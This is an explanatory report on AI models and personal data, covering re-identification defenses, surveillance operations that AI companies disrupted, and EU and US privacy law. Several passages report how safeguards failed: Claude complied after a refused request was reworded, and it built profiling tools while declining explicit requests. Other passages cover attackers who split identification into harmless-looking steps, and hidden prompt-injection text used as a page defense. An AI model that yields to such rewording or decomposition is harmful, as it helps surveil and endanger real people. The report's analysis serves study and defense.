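Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, use a model to rewrite text. Their method, AURA, first uses a model with web search to find details that could identify the speaker. It then masks those passages, writes several replacements, and keeps the version that reveals the least. They tested it on 53 real interviews that an agent had already linked to a person or a small group, and had three models try to identify the speakers again. The last column shows how much of the content a researcher could still use, measured by whether details about the speaker and the speaker's views could both be recovered.

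| Treatment | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash | Content kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking software | 26 of 53 | 40 of 53 | 27 of 53 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 12 | 18 | 11 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 24 | 33 | 23 | 96.5% |
| Earlier model-based anonymizer | 11 | 12 | 10 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with an open-weight model | 2 | 7 | 2 | 76.1% |
| Random word changes, strongest setting | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0% |

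The random word changes have a mathematical privacy guarantee, but at the strongest setting they destroy the text. AURA has no such guarantee, and a better search agent might find people that these three missed. The detailed instruction did worse than the short one, perhaps because it also told the model what to preserve.

Rewriting a comment is most useful before it is posted. Lermen and colleagues took their Reddit data from bulk copies that anyone can download, so a comment that Odile edits today would remain unedited in older copies. She could still use a tool like AURA on future comments.

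#### Limits on bulk access

Lermen and colleagues recommend that platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated scraping and restrict bulk exports, but they didn't test these measures. Such limits should hinder the four-stage system, which needs tens of thousands of candidate profiles. They would do little against an agent that needs only one person's comments, and they wouldn't affect copies of user data already in circulation. AutoProfiler collected its data through the official interfaces of Reddit and Twitter, within their terms of use.

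#### Refusals and misuse monitoring

AI companies could also train their models to refuse such requests, or watch for users who try to identify people. Models rarely refused in 2023. Staab and colleagues found refusal rates from 0% to 10.7%, depending on the company, and many of the refusals at the company with the highest rate seem to have been reactions to upsetting subjects in the comments. Li and colleagues saw no refusals from the three newer models they tested.

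When Wen and Li added an explicit instruction to protect privacy, the average success rate fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Two setups stopped naming anyone correctly, while the success rate of Llama 4 Maverick rose slightly. But many of the models kept searching and only left out the name. Of the 989 answers that withheld the name, 37% came after a search that had already found the right person, and 58% described the person's job, employer or research in enough detail to help someone else look them up. In the experiment by Ko and colleagues, a similar instruction almost eliminated linking by Claude 4.5 when the user named a target, but its success at the legitimate part of the task fell from 99% to 45%. GPT-5's success at that part fell by only five points.

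These instructions help only when the company running the model adds them, since a watcher would leave them out. Lermen and colleagues recommend monitoring but doubt that it can work well, because each step of their system looks like ordinary summarizing, searching or ranking. Wen and Li's results support this doubt. When they split the work into harmless-looking steps that never mentioned identifying anybody, they still found 27 of their 43 confirmed matches. Two of their five best setups used open-weight models, which a watcher can run where no company sees the requests.

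#### Hidden text on profile pages

Odile needs customers to find her number, so it makes no sense for her to mask it on her own website. Many people write their email addresses in a form like "odile AT tidemail DOT example", but an attacker can get round that by telling the model to read "AT" as "@". Liu and colleagues tried prompt injection, a technique attackers normally use, as a defense. They added text to the page's code that visitors can't see but a model reads, telling the model to give a wrong answer.

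The hidden text protected email addresses better than older tricks did, and it also worked for other details, such as names and job histories. Attackers who knew about it and tried to counter it had limited success. However, the experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, and developers have since had strong reasons to make models ignore instructions hidden in web pages. The defense also works only if the attacker's software reads the page's code. The hidden text would not affect a model working from a screenshot or a person copying the details by hand.

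## Surveillance uses on record and what memorized data adds

Police units, intelligence contractors and hackers already use general-purpose chatbots to watch people. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run the chatbots, which can read their customers' requests and choose which cases to publish. These companies cannot see what people do with open-weight models on their own hardware.

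### Operations that AI companies caught

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. In more than ten of them, people used its Claude models to monitor others or to build the means of doing so. The table lists seven of these.

| Operator, according to Anthropic | People watched | Where the information came from | What Claude did |
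|---|---|---|---|
| S2T, an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance vendor, or someone acting for it | Social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf | Posts uploaded in batches of about 25 | Estimated each poster's location, demographic group and politics |
| Possibly a contractor for Chinese state security | Uyghurs in Syria | Messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels | Profiled possible recruits and drafted messages to them |
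| A China-based religious affairs desk | Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist, Falun Gong and Taiwanese Christian figures | Web pages and social media in several languages | Filled in dossier templates |
| Chinese police and state security offices | Petitioners, rights defenders and activists abroad | Websites and a government surveillance database | Wrote daily reports and sorted people into categories of "control" |
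| Two Iranian security units | Iranians at home and abroad | 155,216 tweets and a state case-file system | Named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts and built tools to harvest identities |
| A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service | Users of about 25 million SIM cards | Call records, texts, intercepted calls and state registries | Wrote the software |
| An Iran-linked hacking group | Hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora | An existing target list and public sources | Ran an automated profiling tool |

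In all seven cases, the facts about people came from outside the model. Claude may have recalled some background about a well-known cardinal, but anyone can look that up. One of the Chinese users got Claude to name ten private citizens for "control", which included measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring of their movements. Those names almost certainly came from the material the user supplied, since a model is unlikely to have memorized the names of ten local petitioners.

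Claude mostly saved the operators work. According to Anthropic, a Chinese religious affairs unit that once had many teams of analysts now works from a single office and produces thousands of investigations a month. The user who approached people in Syria knew no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in the local dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. This user also singled out targets with relatives still in Xinjiang, whom the Chinese authorities could use as leverage against them.

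Claude's refusals stopped only some of this. It first refused the request that led to the ten names, then complied when the user reworded it. It turned down the Iranian units' explicit requests for profiles but built many of the tools they asked for, including a program that matched phone numbers to identities. This fits the experiments in which researchers split an identification task into harmless-looking steps and still succeeded.

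Outsiders can't check most of these accounts, because Anthropic doesn't publish the conversations. The company reports low confidence about who was responsible for the Syrian operation and high confidence about the Iranian units. The S2T case has some independent support, because the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a similar product in 2023, based on a leaked brochure.

In Mali, Anthropic closed the consultant's account, but the platform kept running because it uses models on the agency's premises, where no AI company can see what the agency asks them to do. The models write an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. The consultant had Claude remove the step that required a warrant first.

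OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes smaller cases involving users with apparent links to the Chinese government. One asked ChatGPT who funded an X account that criticized the government, and another asked who had organized a petition in Mongolia. The models returned only public information, which did not identify the funders or the organizers. A third user wanted help with a proposal for software that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of travel by Uyghurs the user classed as high-risk.

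In another case, CyberScoop reports, a Chinese law enforcement official asked ChatGPT to review reports on a worldwide campaign to track and silence critics of the Chinese government. The official supplied the information to the model, and OpenAI learned of the campaign from it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) adds that the company's investigators found online activity consistent with some of the tactics the official described.

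In January 2025, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that Iranian state-backed hackers had used Gemini for similar reconnaissance, researching defense experts and organizations.

### Immigration enforcement in the United States

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has left one of the clearest records among police agencies that buy AI tools. Its parent, the Department of Homeland Security, publishes an inventory of its AI systems. The entry *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* covers ELITE, which ICE bought from the software company Palantir. ELITE uses commercial language models to extract addresses from rap sheets and warrants, which are hard to search because their layouts vary. Officers then decide which addresses to act on.

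The models can process these files without any memorized data about the people in them. Their developers trained them on public text, and ICE supplied no training data. But an officer could previously hold a record and lack the time to read it, which gave people some practical obscurity even inside government, and the models remove some of that protection. The department decided that ELITE is not "high-impact" because officers check its output. The entry does not include a rate for wrong addresses.

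A second entry from the Department of Homeland Security describes a tool that summarizes tips from the public and recommends a case category. The tool also uses commercial models with no extra training on agency data. FedScoop notes that Palantir appears in the inventory for the first time this year, although it has long been a supplier.

ICE also pays private firms for skip tracing, the debt collector's term for finding someone who has moved. A Scripps News investigation, cited by The Marshall Project (2026), found contracts with 13 companies that could be worth $1.2 billion. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE agents aren’t solely on the streets* (2026), ICE sends each company up to 50,000 names a month, and the companies search databases and use AI to help find people. 404 Media's *ICE Contracts Company Making Bounty Hunter AI Agents* identifies one supplier, AI Solutions 87,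 which advertises that its agents find people and map their families and associates. The procurement records show only that ICE paid the company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

In August 2026, ICE placed $57.1 million of new skip-tracing orders with 14 firms, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported*, which summarizes work by the research group Project Salt Box. The firms search public records, commercial databases and the web, then send someone to photograph the address. They earn bonuses based on how many people they find. The visit can catch the software's mistakes, but the bonuses give firms little reason to drop a doubtful match.

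### Stalkers, criminals and political groups

There is much less evidence about surveillance by private parties. In December 2025 the technology site Futurism reported that Grok, xAI's chatbot, gave out the home addresses of people who are not public figures when given little more than a name. Grok can search the web, and people-search sites sell such addresses, so it probably found them online. The earlier case of the doctoral student who obtained a colleague's phone number from Gemini remains unexplained.

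Criminals usually supply the data they want a model to analyze. Anthropic (2025) describes a user who had Claude analyze stealer logs, which are files of passwords and browsing data that malicious software copies from infected computers, and profile the victims. In its later report, Anthropic describes people it links to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, who analyzed 51,944 archived messages to build psychological profiles of dozens of individuals inside Iran. They also had Claude read about 8,400 posts by a real activist and then impersonate him.

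### The Pentagon and domestic surveillance

The most public dispute was over possible government surveillance. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon asked for the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* reports that the Pentagon's technology chief thought no further restriction was necessary because the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans.

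The two sides disagreed partly about what counts as surveillance. In his *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive pointed out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. AI could then "assemble this scattered, individually innocuous data into a comprehensive picture" of anyone's life. The danger Amodei described comes from purchased records and does not depend on what Claude has memorized.

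In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic sued. In late August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, struck down one designation as unconstitutional retaliation. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) quotes Lin's observation that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with a company it called a possible saboteur. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority accepted that overly constrained models might shut down during a military operation.

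Anthropic wants all the appeals court's judges to rehear its Pentagon case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks they probably will, because since 2018 the court has reversed three major rulings that favored the executive.

OpenAI signed its own agreement during the dispute and added a clause on surveillance days later. The clause, published in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with commercially acquired personal data. The company also keeps the models on cloud servers where it can run its own checks. Tech Policy Press' *Five unresolved issues in OpenAI's deal with the Department of Defense* warns that the words "intentionally" and "deliberate" could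 make the clause largely ineffective, because an analyst who searches a huge dataset for foreigners will also see data about Americans. Neither company has published evidence that the Pentagon used its models to watch Americans.

### What weights add to other sources

No documented case depends on memorized data. OpenAI doesn't say whether its models' answers about the X account and the Mongolian petition came from web searches or memorized data, but the models gave the users nothing that was hard to find. The record is incomplete because nobody can see a person questioning an offline model, whereas a company can see a customer upload 155,216 tweets. Extraction experiments are a separate reason to expect memorized data to add little.

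Suppose a skip-tracing firm with 50,000 names asked a model for each person's phone number. The best available measurement for such a search is the test on GPT-J, in which 256 queries per person yielded the right number for 2 of 436 people. At that rate the firm would get about 230 correct numbers among as many as 12.8 million candidates. This estimate is generous because all 436 people in the test appeared in GPT-J's training data, and most people on the firm's list probably wouldn't appear in a model's. Larger models may do better.

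Other surveillance sources are much stronger than memorized data. 404 Media's *ICE to Buy Tool that Tracks Locations* describes a product with billions of location points from hundreds of millions of phones, updated daily and searchable alongside social media. Just Security cites reports that US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The military has also reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day. A model's weights do not change after training, so they cannot show where someone's phone has been since then.

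Memorized data also goes out of date. If a tenth of home addresses change every year, about 27% of the addresses in the training text will be wrong three years after it was collected (1 − 0.9³). A data broker can correct its records, but a downloaded model will keep giving the old addresses for as long as people use it.

Face recognition starts from a photograph of a stranger and returns a record from a database. It also makes dangerous mistakes. Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI surveillance arsenal grows as agency defies courts* mentions a woman whom an ICE face-matching app misidentified twice in one raid, though the agency calls the app's results "definitive". But an officer can compare the matched record with the person standing there, while an address invented by a language model has no record to compare it with.

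An officer might not check a model's answer. Just Security points to automation bias, the habit of presuming that a machine is right, and to the blame an analyst risks for ignoring a warning that turns out to be true. It also cites a study in which five language models overestimated the chance that their answers were correct by 20% to 60%. Someone put on a watchlist because of a fabricated answer would find it very hard to get removed.

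#### Facts deleted from the web

A model's weights could be valuable when they hold a fact that has vanished from the web. If someone moved to escape a former partner and got every directory to delete their new number, a model trained before the deletion might still give it out. Cheng and colleagues extracted 127 contact details from pages that had vanished, which shows that models can retain such information. But they confirmed those details in web archives, so their method could not have detected a fact that survived only in a model.

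For someone in hiding, even a small chance of being found matters. Deleting a page protects Odile from most people searching for her, but she has no practical way to learn whether a model trained on the page before it was deleted can still reveal its contents.

#### Queries nobody can log

A search engine, a data broker and a chatbot company can keep records of who asked about whom. Police forces use such logs to catch officers who look up former partners. An open-weight model running offline leaves no record outside the user's computer, so if a stalker asked it about Odile, no company would have a log that a court could demand.

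Running a model locally leaves no outside records, which matters most when the user also has a database. The Malian agency, for example, uses local models to write dossiers from intercepted calls. A stalker who has only the weights can also ask questions in secret, but most of the answers are useless, and checking one means calling the number or visiting the house, which leaves evidence.

Wen and Li's tests showed that models without web search are better at recognizing someone than at reciting a phone number. A company that received an anonymous complaint could try to identify the writer this way without sending the text to anyone, though it would probably fail if the writer were a warehouse worker with no public presence.

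### Models trained on files about people

The low rates apply to people whose details happened to be in a training set. A watcher could instead fine-tune a model on files about its targets, repeating each file until the model learns it. In experiments by Nakka and colleagues, fine-tuning GPT-J on emails roughly quadrupled the success rate of attacks that start from only a name.

A model that has memorized personal data would still be a poor substitute for a database when the task is looking people up. A name, birth date, phone number and coded address fit in about 200 bits, so records on 25 million people take up 625 megabytes, and a database returns each one exactly. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at the common 16 bits each, takes up 16 gigabytes, about 26 times as much, and would get many of the entries wrong. The database is also easier to correct and can show which document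 a fact came from.

An agency has better reasons to train a model on its files if it wants the model to learn patterns. In March 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Israel's signals intelligence agency, Unit 8200, was building a language model from about 100 billion words of Arabic in intercepted Palestinian phone calls and messages. The unit wanted a chatbot that understands spoken dialects and can answer questions about people under surveillance. The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not establish whether the unit had deployed it. This is the clearest known case of a model deliberately trained on surveillance data. Nobody outside the unit has tested what the model memorized, and the chatbot may also search the unit's records to answer questions about individuals.

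A watcher might also train a model to sort people into groups. The evidence Anthropic gathered on the S2T operation includes a synthetic training corpus and a classifier that tracked certain hashtags. Such a classifier would assign Odile to a group because her posts resemble other people's, so it doesn't need to have memorized anyone's data.

Memorization is also a risk for the agency. If the agency fine-tunes a model on informants' reports to improve its summaries, an officer with access to the model but not to the reports might be able to extract a name. Personal data could also survive a deletion order in a fine-tuned model, because an inspector who finds no database might not think to query the model. There seem to be no public reports of either so far.

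### Rules for the person asking

European law regulates whoever uses personal data, so it can apply to someone who uses an AI model for surveillance as well as to the model's developer. If an employer has a chatbot compile a file on someone, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the employer to have a legal ground and normally to tell that person within a month. Stricter rules apply to guesses about health or politics, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice extended these rules to sensitive facts that someone can deduce indirectly. The GDPR also limits decisions with serious effects that a computer makes alone, including through profiling. In 2023 the Court applied this limit to a credit score because lenders relied on it heavily, so the limit may still apply when a human formally approves the decision.

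Police in the EU work under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. It allows them to process sensitive data only where strictly necessary and forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of such data. Police must also distinguish facts from personal assessments as far as possible, which is hard when a chatbot's answer mixes retrieved and invented statements. The directive requires police systems to log who consulted or combined which records, and an officer who questions an open-weight model on a private laptop bypasses this safeguard. Intelligence services are largely exempt from these rules because national security lies outside EU law.

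The EU AI Act bans certain practices outright, and the bans have applied since February 2025. Three of them bear on surveillance:

- predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits
- building face recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the web or from security cameras
- using biometric data, such as faces or voices, to infer sensitive traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation

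The last ban doesn't cover inferences from writing, so it doesn't apply to a system that guesses political views from posts, as in the S2T case. The GDPR's rules on sensitive data would still apply in Europe. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

The Fourth Amendment is the main limit on government surveillance in the United States, and agencies have found a way around it by buying data. According to Just Security, the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the government needs a warrant to compel a phone company to hand over seven days of location history. In June 2026, the Court extended that reasoning to shorter periods in *Chatrie v. United States*. Agencies maintain that neither ruling applies to data they buy.

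A bill to close this gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, passed the House in 2024, but the Senate did not take it up. Similar bills are pending, and in March 2026 the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) joined other state law officials in a letter urging Congress to act. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, Scott (2026) wants Congress to make such a reform a condition of renewing the law that permits warrantless foreign surveillance.

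Executive rules leave agencies much discretion. Under a 2024 framework, intelligence agencies must protect sensitive purchased data, but each agency decides which data are sensitive. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced the Biden-era rules on AI in national security with a memorandum that requires respect for civil liberties but, in Just Security's reading, does not detail how agencies should ensure it.

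AI companies' usage policies apply to everyone with an account. Anthropic's policy forbids non-consensual surveillance and profiling, and the company enforces it by closing accounts, as the cases in Mali and China show. Some open-weight models come with similar terms. Meta's policy for its Llama models, for example, bars users from inferring private information about people without a legal right to do so. But Meta can't see what people do with a downloaded copy, and many other developers release models under standard open-source licences that set no conditions on use.

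The table shows how far each rule reaches someone who downloads an open-weight model and uses it at home to investigate Odile.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Does it reach a private person at home? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Anyone who handles personal data, except for purely personal or household purposes | Sometimes, and clearly if the person publishes the file |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Police and other criminal justice authorities | No |
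| AI Act bans | Companies, public bodies and professionals | No, because personal non-professional use is exempt |
| Fourth Amendment and US rules on purchased data | Government | No |
| Chatbot usage policies | Account holders | No |
| Licences for open-weight models | Anyone who accepts the terms | In theory, if the licence restricts use |
| Stalking and harassment laws | Everyone | Yes, once the conduct meets the definition |

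The GDPR's household exemption is narrow. In 2014 the Court of Justice refused it to a Czech homeowner whose security camera also filmed the street and the house opposite. A stalker's file on a stranger would probably fall outside it too, but a data protection authority could act only if it knew the file existed.

Criminal law offers more protection once the stalker acts on the file. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women requires member states to criminalize, by June 2027, repeated online surveillance of a person's movements and activities that is likely to cause serious harm. They must also criminalize publishing someone's personal data to incite others to harm them. The US federal stalking statute requires a course of conduct that uses the mail, electronic communications or interstate travel, so asking an offline model a few questions would not qualify. If the stalker then sent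 Odile threatening messages, the statute could apply, and the police might find the file on the stalker's computer.

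## Whether a trained model contains personal data in law

If an employer has a chatbot compile a file on Odile Brannock, the GDPR applies because the file is personal data. Before anyone has asked the model about her, the GDPR applies to a company that keeps a copy of it only if the weights themselves are personal data.

If a model's weights are personal data, storing, copying and downloading them all count as processing. Every organization that does so needs a legal ground, has to keep the file secure and must respond when people ask what it holds about them. Francis, Do and Gray point out in *Do LLMs Contain Personal Information?* that buying a model would then carry the same duties as buying a large database of personal information. A filter that stops the model from giving out someone's number might not satisfy a deletion request, because the company has to keep the number to block it.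 If the weights are not personal data, these duties begin only when personal data appears in prompts or answers.

Under EU law, information is personal data if it relates to a person and that person is identifiable by means that someone is reasonably likely to use. The EU's Court of Justice disregards a means if the risk of identification is insignificant in practice, for example because identifying the person is illegal or would take disproportionate time, money and labor. European regulators have disagreed about how both requirements apply to a model's weights.

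### Hamburg's argument that weights hold no personal data

The data protection authority of the German state of Hamburg has made the clearest case that a trained model does not contain personal data. Its *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) starts from the way a model breaks text into tokens. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model stores numbers that reflect which tokens tend to follow which. An IP address or a vehicle identification number points to a particular person or their property, but a fragment such as "ller" does not, so the authority concludes that nothing in the weights relates to anyone.

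Extraction attacks don't change the authority's view. A model may produce a true detail by coincidence, and an attacker needs expertise and usually the training data to tell whether that has happened. Bypassing a developer's safeguards might also be a crime under German law. The authority therefore doubts that anyone is reasonably likely to use such attacks.

On this view, data protection law doesn't apply to a model file stored on a company's server. Unlawful training doesn't make it unlawful for someone else to use the model. Odile can demand correction or deletion only of a chatbot's inputs and outputs. The authority still advises companies to install filters against extraction. Denmark's regulator had taken a similar position in 2023, comparing a model to a statistical report.

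The argument from tokens would also imply that a text file contains no personal data, because the file stores letters as numbers and none of those numbers relates to anyone by itself. Yet the file relates to Odile because software can recover her details from it. The Hamburg authority rejects a similar comparison with encryption because no key restores the whole training text. That is true, but the legal question concerns information about one person. A model that completes Odile's name with her ten-digit number holds about 33 bits of information that a model trained without her data would lack.

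Later evidence also undercuts the claim about effort. Cheng and colleagues obtained contact details from commercial models for about a cent per person and checked them with web searches, without using any training data. The authority's point about coincidence has more support, because Luo and colleagues later found that clues in the prompt explained most of the correct answers they examined.

Not all other German regulators agreed. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the Baden-Wuerttemberg data protection authority noted in October 2024 that numbers used to encode data can identify a person.

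### The European Board's test

The Irish regulator asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, to settle whether trained models contain personal data. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) rejects a single answer for all models. According to the opinion, personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters even if the model was not designed to reveal them.

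A model built to provide information about people in its training data cannot count as anonymous. The Board's examples are a model fine-tuned on recordings of someone's voice to mimic it, and a model designed to answer questions about specific people with personal data from its training. A company that trained a chatbot on its staff files so managers could ask about employees would fall into this category.

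For any other model trained on personal data, regulators must decide case by case. The model is anonymous only if two things are both very unlikely, given the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

- that someone extracts personal data about people in the training data directly from the model
- that someone obtains such data by querying the model, whether or not they intended to

Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", meaning every person whose data the developer used, so a low average is not enough. The Board also counts inaccurate personal data that a model has inferred statistically, so errors are not automatically excluded.

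A developer that claims its model contains no personal data has to provide the evidence. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the developer's measures work, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks tested. Regulators may expect more testing of a model that anyone can download than of one that only a company's employees can access.

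The Board and the Hamburg authority differ most sharply on unlawfully trained models. If such a model still contains personal data, the Board expects another company that deploys it to have checked how the developer obtained the data and whether a court or regulator has found an infringement. The check should be more thorough where the use is riskier. In the Board's view, the earlier violation has no effect on the model's later use only if the model is anonymous.

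### The argument for regulating disclosure

In *LLMs Are Not Databases*, Stout (2026) argues from American law that regulators should look at a model's outputs. Stout writes for the International Center for Law & Economics, a US think tank. A database stores entries that someone can look up, while a model stores probabilities and usually generates its answers anew. Federal privacy statutes also regulate particular organizations and what they do with information. For example, the health privacy law binds hospitals and insurers when they use or disclose patient records. None of the federal statutes Stout reviews treats a model's parameters as records.

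Stout adds that memorization is rare. In tests of recent large models, about 1% to 4% of prompts taken from training text led the model to continue that text word for word. In the GPT-2 experiment that Wallace and colleagues described, researchers confirmed 604 memorized passages among 600,000 outputs, which Stout presents as a rate of 0.1%. But the researchers checked only 1,800 of the outputs by hand, so 0.1% is a minimum.

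Such rates are also weak evidence of whether a model holds a particular person's details, and Stout acknowledges that tests on ordinary text don't measure this. He counts phone numbers among the predictable strings that models copy easily, but the ten digits after a predictable phrase such as "call us at" are not themselves predictable.

The case for regulating disclosure is stronger on policy grounds, because it directs legal effort at answers that reach someone and avoids treating an invented birthday as a leaked record. This approach works best when a company runs the chatbot and can be held responsible for its answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes one file, and a stalker who extracts Odile's number from it at home discloses the number to nobody. A law that covers only disclosure would not apply until the stalker uses the number.

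### The French procedure, applied to a model

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, has turned the Board's test into a procedure for developers. *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), published in English in January, requires the analysis for every model whose training data included personal data.

Heron is a fictitious open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. Its developer trained it on five trillion tokens of web text, including the directories that list Odile, and fine-tuned it on 200,000 emails from a ferry company's customers.

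#### Warning signs

The developer first looks for signs that the model may have memorized personal data. The CNIL's list includes differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the model.

| Warning sign | Heron |
|---|---|
| Identifying details in the training data, such as names and addresses | Yes, in web pages and emails |
| Rare or unusual records | Yes, such as the one customer who travels with pianos |
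| Exact or near duplicates | The developer removed only exact ones |
| Many parameters for the amount of training data | No |
| A model that fits its training data too closely | Slightly, after fine-tuning |
| Training without a formal guarantee such as differential privacy | Yes |
| Fine-tuning on personal data | Yes |
| A model designed to produce text like its training data | Yes |
| Published attacks that worked on similar models | Yes |

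A single sign that a model contains personal data can be enough to require testing, but the absence of signs does not prove that it contains none. Heron, for example, has few parameters for the amount of text it was trained on, but it could still have stored a few thousand phone numbers.

#### Attack tests

The developer then attacks its own model, starting with the easiest methods. Suppose it gets the results below. The last column, which the CNIL doesn't require, shows how often Heron guesses correctly, measured on similar people who were not in its training data.

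| Attack | Right for people in the training data | Right for similar people outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Ask once for a phone number, giving a name | 3 of 1,000 | 3 of 1,000 |
| Ask many times for a ferry customer's email address, giving a name | 310 of 1,000 | 90 of 1,000 |
| Supply the text before a phone number that appears at least 50 times on the web | 240 of 1,000 | 12 of 1,000 |

The simple question works no better than guessing, but with the repeated questions Heron is right about 220 more customers in every thousand than it would be by guessing.

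At this point the developer can either stop and assume that all types of personal data in the training set are as easy to extract as the customers' addresses, or keep testing to find out which types are at greater risk. The CNIL gives the example of a hospital that fine-tunes a model on medical reports and finds that simple queries extract personal data from the web text it was first trained on. If the hospital stops there, it must treat the medical reports as equally easy to extract. Further tests might show that the reports are harder to extract, which would change the hospital's legal obligations.

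#### Means reasonably likely to be used

A successful attack counts only if someone is reasonably likely to carry it out. The CNIL tells developers to consider what extra information an attacker would need, what it would cost to get and what technology is available. They must also consider people who were never supposed to have access.

Anyone can download Heron and question it a million times without the developer's knowledge, and an attacker needs only a customer's name to ask for their address. That attack is plainly realistic. Prompting the model with the text that precedes the address is less realistic, because it mainly helps someone who has only a fragment of the page.

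Heron is therefore not anonymous. The GDPR applies to the developer and to every organization that downloads the file, including those that want it only to summarize invoices.

#### The model and the system around it

According to the CNIL, using a system built on a model, such as a chatbot with filters, may fall outside the GDPR even when the model itself remains subject to it. Users must be unable to access or reconstruct the model, and personal data must be very unlikely to come out of the system. The provider can restrict access, alter answers and log use, but it must always test the finished system by attacking it.

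Heron's developer could offer such a chatbot, but the filters can't protect the downloadable file because users can run the weights without them. A licence that forbids extraction isn't enough either, because the CNIL accepts legal and contractual limits only as a supplement to technical measures.

The analysis can also become outdated. If someone finds a new attack on a model that its developer considered anonymous, the developer must work out whether a data breach has occurred and, if the breach is likely to put people at risk, notify the CNIL within 72 hours. A developer that did a sound analysis is not necessarily at fault, but the CNIL can still order it to retrain or withdraw the model. Withdrawing Heron would not remove the copies other people have already downloaded.

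### Personal for one holder, anonymous for another

A company that downloads Heron might object that it does not know how to extract personal data from it. The Court of Justice addressed a similar objection in September 2025, in a case about a failed bank.

The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, asked shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular for comments and sent 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte. It replaced each commenter's name with a random code that only the agency could match to a person. In *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the comments were still personal data for the agency but might not be for Deloitte, depending on whether Deloitte could undo the coding or identify the commenters by checking other sources.

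The judges added that data their holder cannot link to anyone can become personal when the holder passes them to someone who can identify the people concerned. They are then personal data for the recipient and, indirectly, for the sender. This matters a great deal for open-weight models. The judges also ruled that the agency should have told commenters that Deloitte would receive their comments, because the duty to inform people depends on what the collector knows when it collects the data.

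The case did not involve AI, but Lewis Silkin (2025), a law firm, expects the ruling to help companies that train models on coded data they can't trace to individuals. The firm notes that a model's ability to memorize could complicate the argument. By the court's reasoning, a developer that publishes a model's weights probably can't rely on its own inability to extract data from them, because others who have the weights may be able to.

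The EDPB built the ruling into new draft guidance, which it adopted for public consultation in July. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) set out three criteria, and data that meet all of them are anonymous:

- **No record isolation:** the data contain no unique combination of attributes that relates to a single individual.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match the data to other information about the same individual.
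- **No inference:** nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an individual from the data.

Failing a criterion doesn't make the data personal, but it requires further analysis of whether someone could identify an individual. The EDPB discusses AI models under the third criterion because a user can prompt a model to reveal something new about a person. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the data, and could not have come from general knowledge.

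#### A legal test for memorization

The draft proposes a test for whether a conclusion relies on a person's data. Let D be the original data, D′ the same data without that person's records, and A the process that produces the data under examination, which for a model is training. If someone can infer a fact about the person equally well from A(D) and A(D′), the inference comes from general patterns, and the result does not relate to that person.

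Suppose Heron gives Odile's email address as odile.brannock@tidemail.example in 20% of attempts, and an otherwise identical model trained without any mention of her does so in 19%. Nearly all of Heron's success comes from the general pattern that people use their names at a common provider. If her address were ferrygrump@tidemail.example, and Heron gave it in 15% of attempts and the other model in 0%, Heron's weights would hold information about her. The chatbot's answer is personal data in both cases, but only the second shows that the model itself contains her data.

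This is the same distinction that Luo and colleagues tried to draw with their overlap measure. But nobody can retrain a large model for each person who asks. The draft also allows a developer to trace how a model reached a conclusion or, if that isn't possible, to show that general knowledge would have been enough to reach it. A comparison with similar people outside the training data, like the one in the Heron table, is an approximation that takes less computation, but its result applies to a group and can miss a person whose number the model stored.

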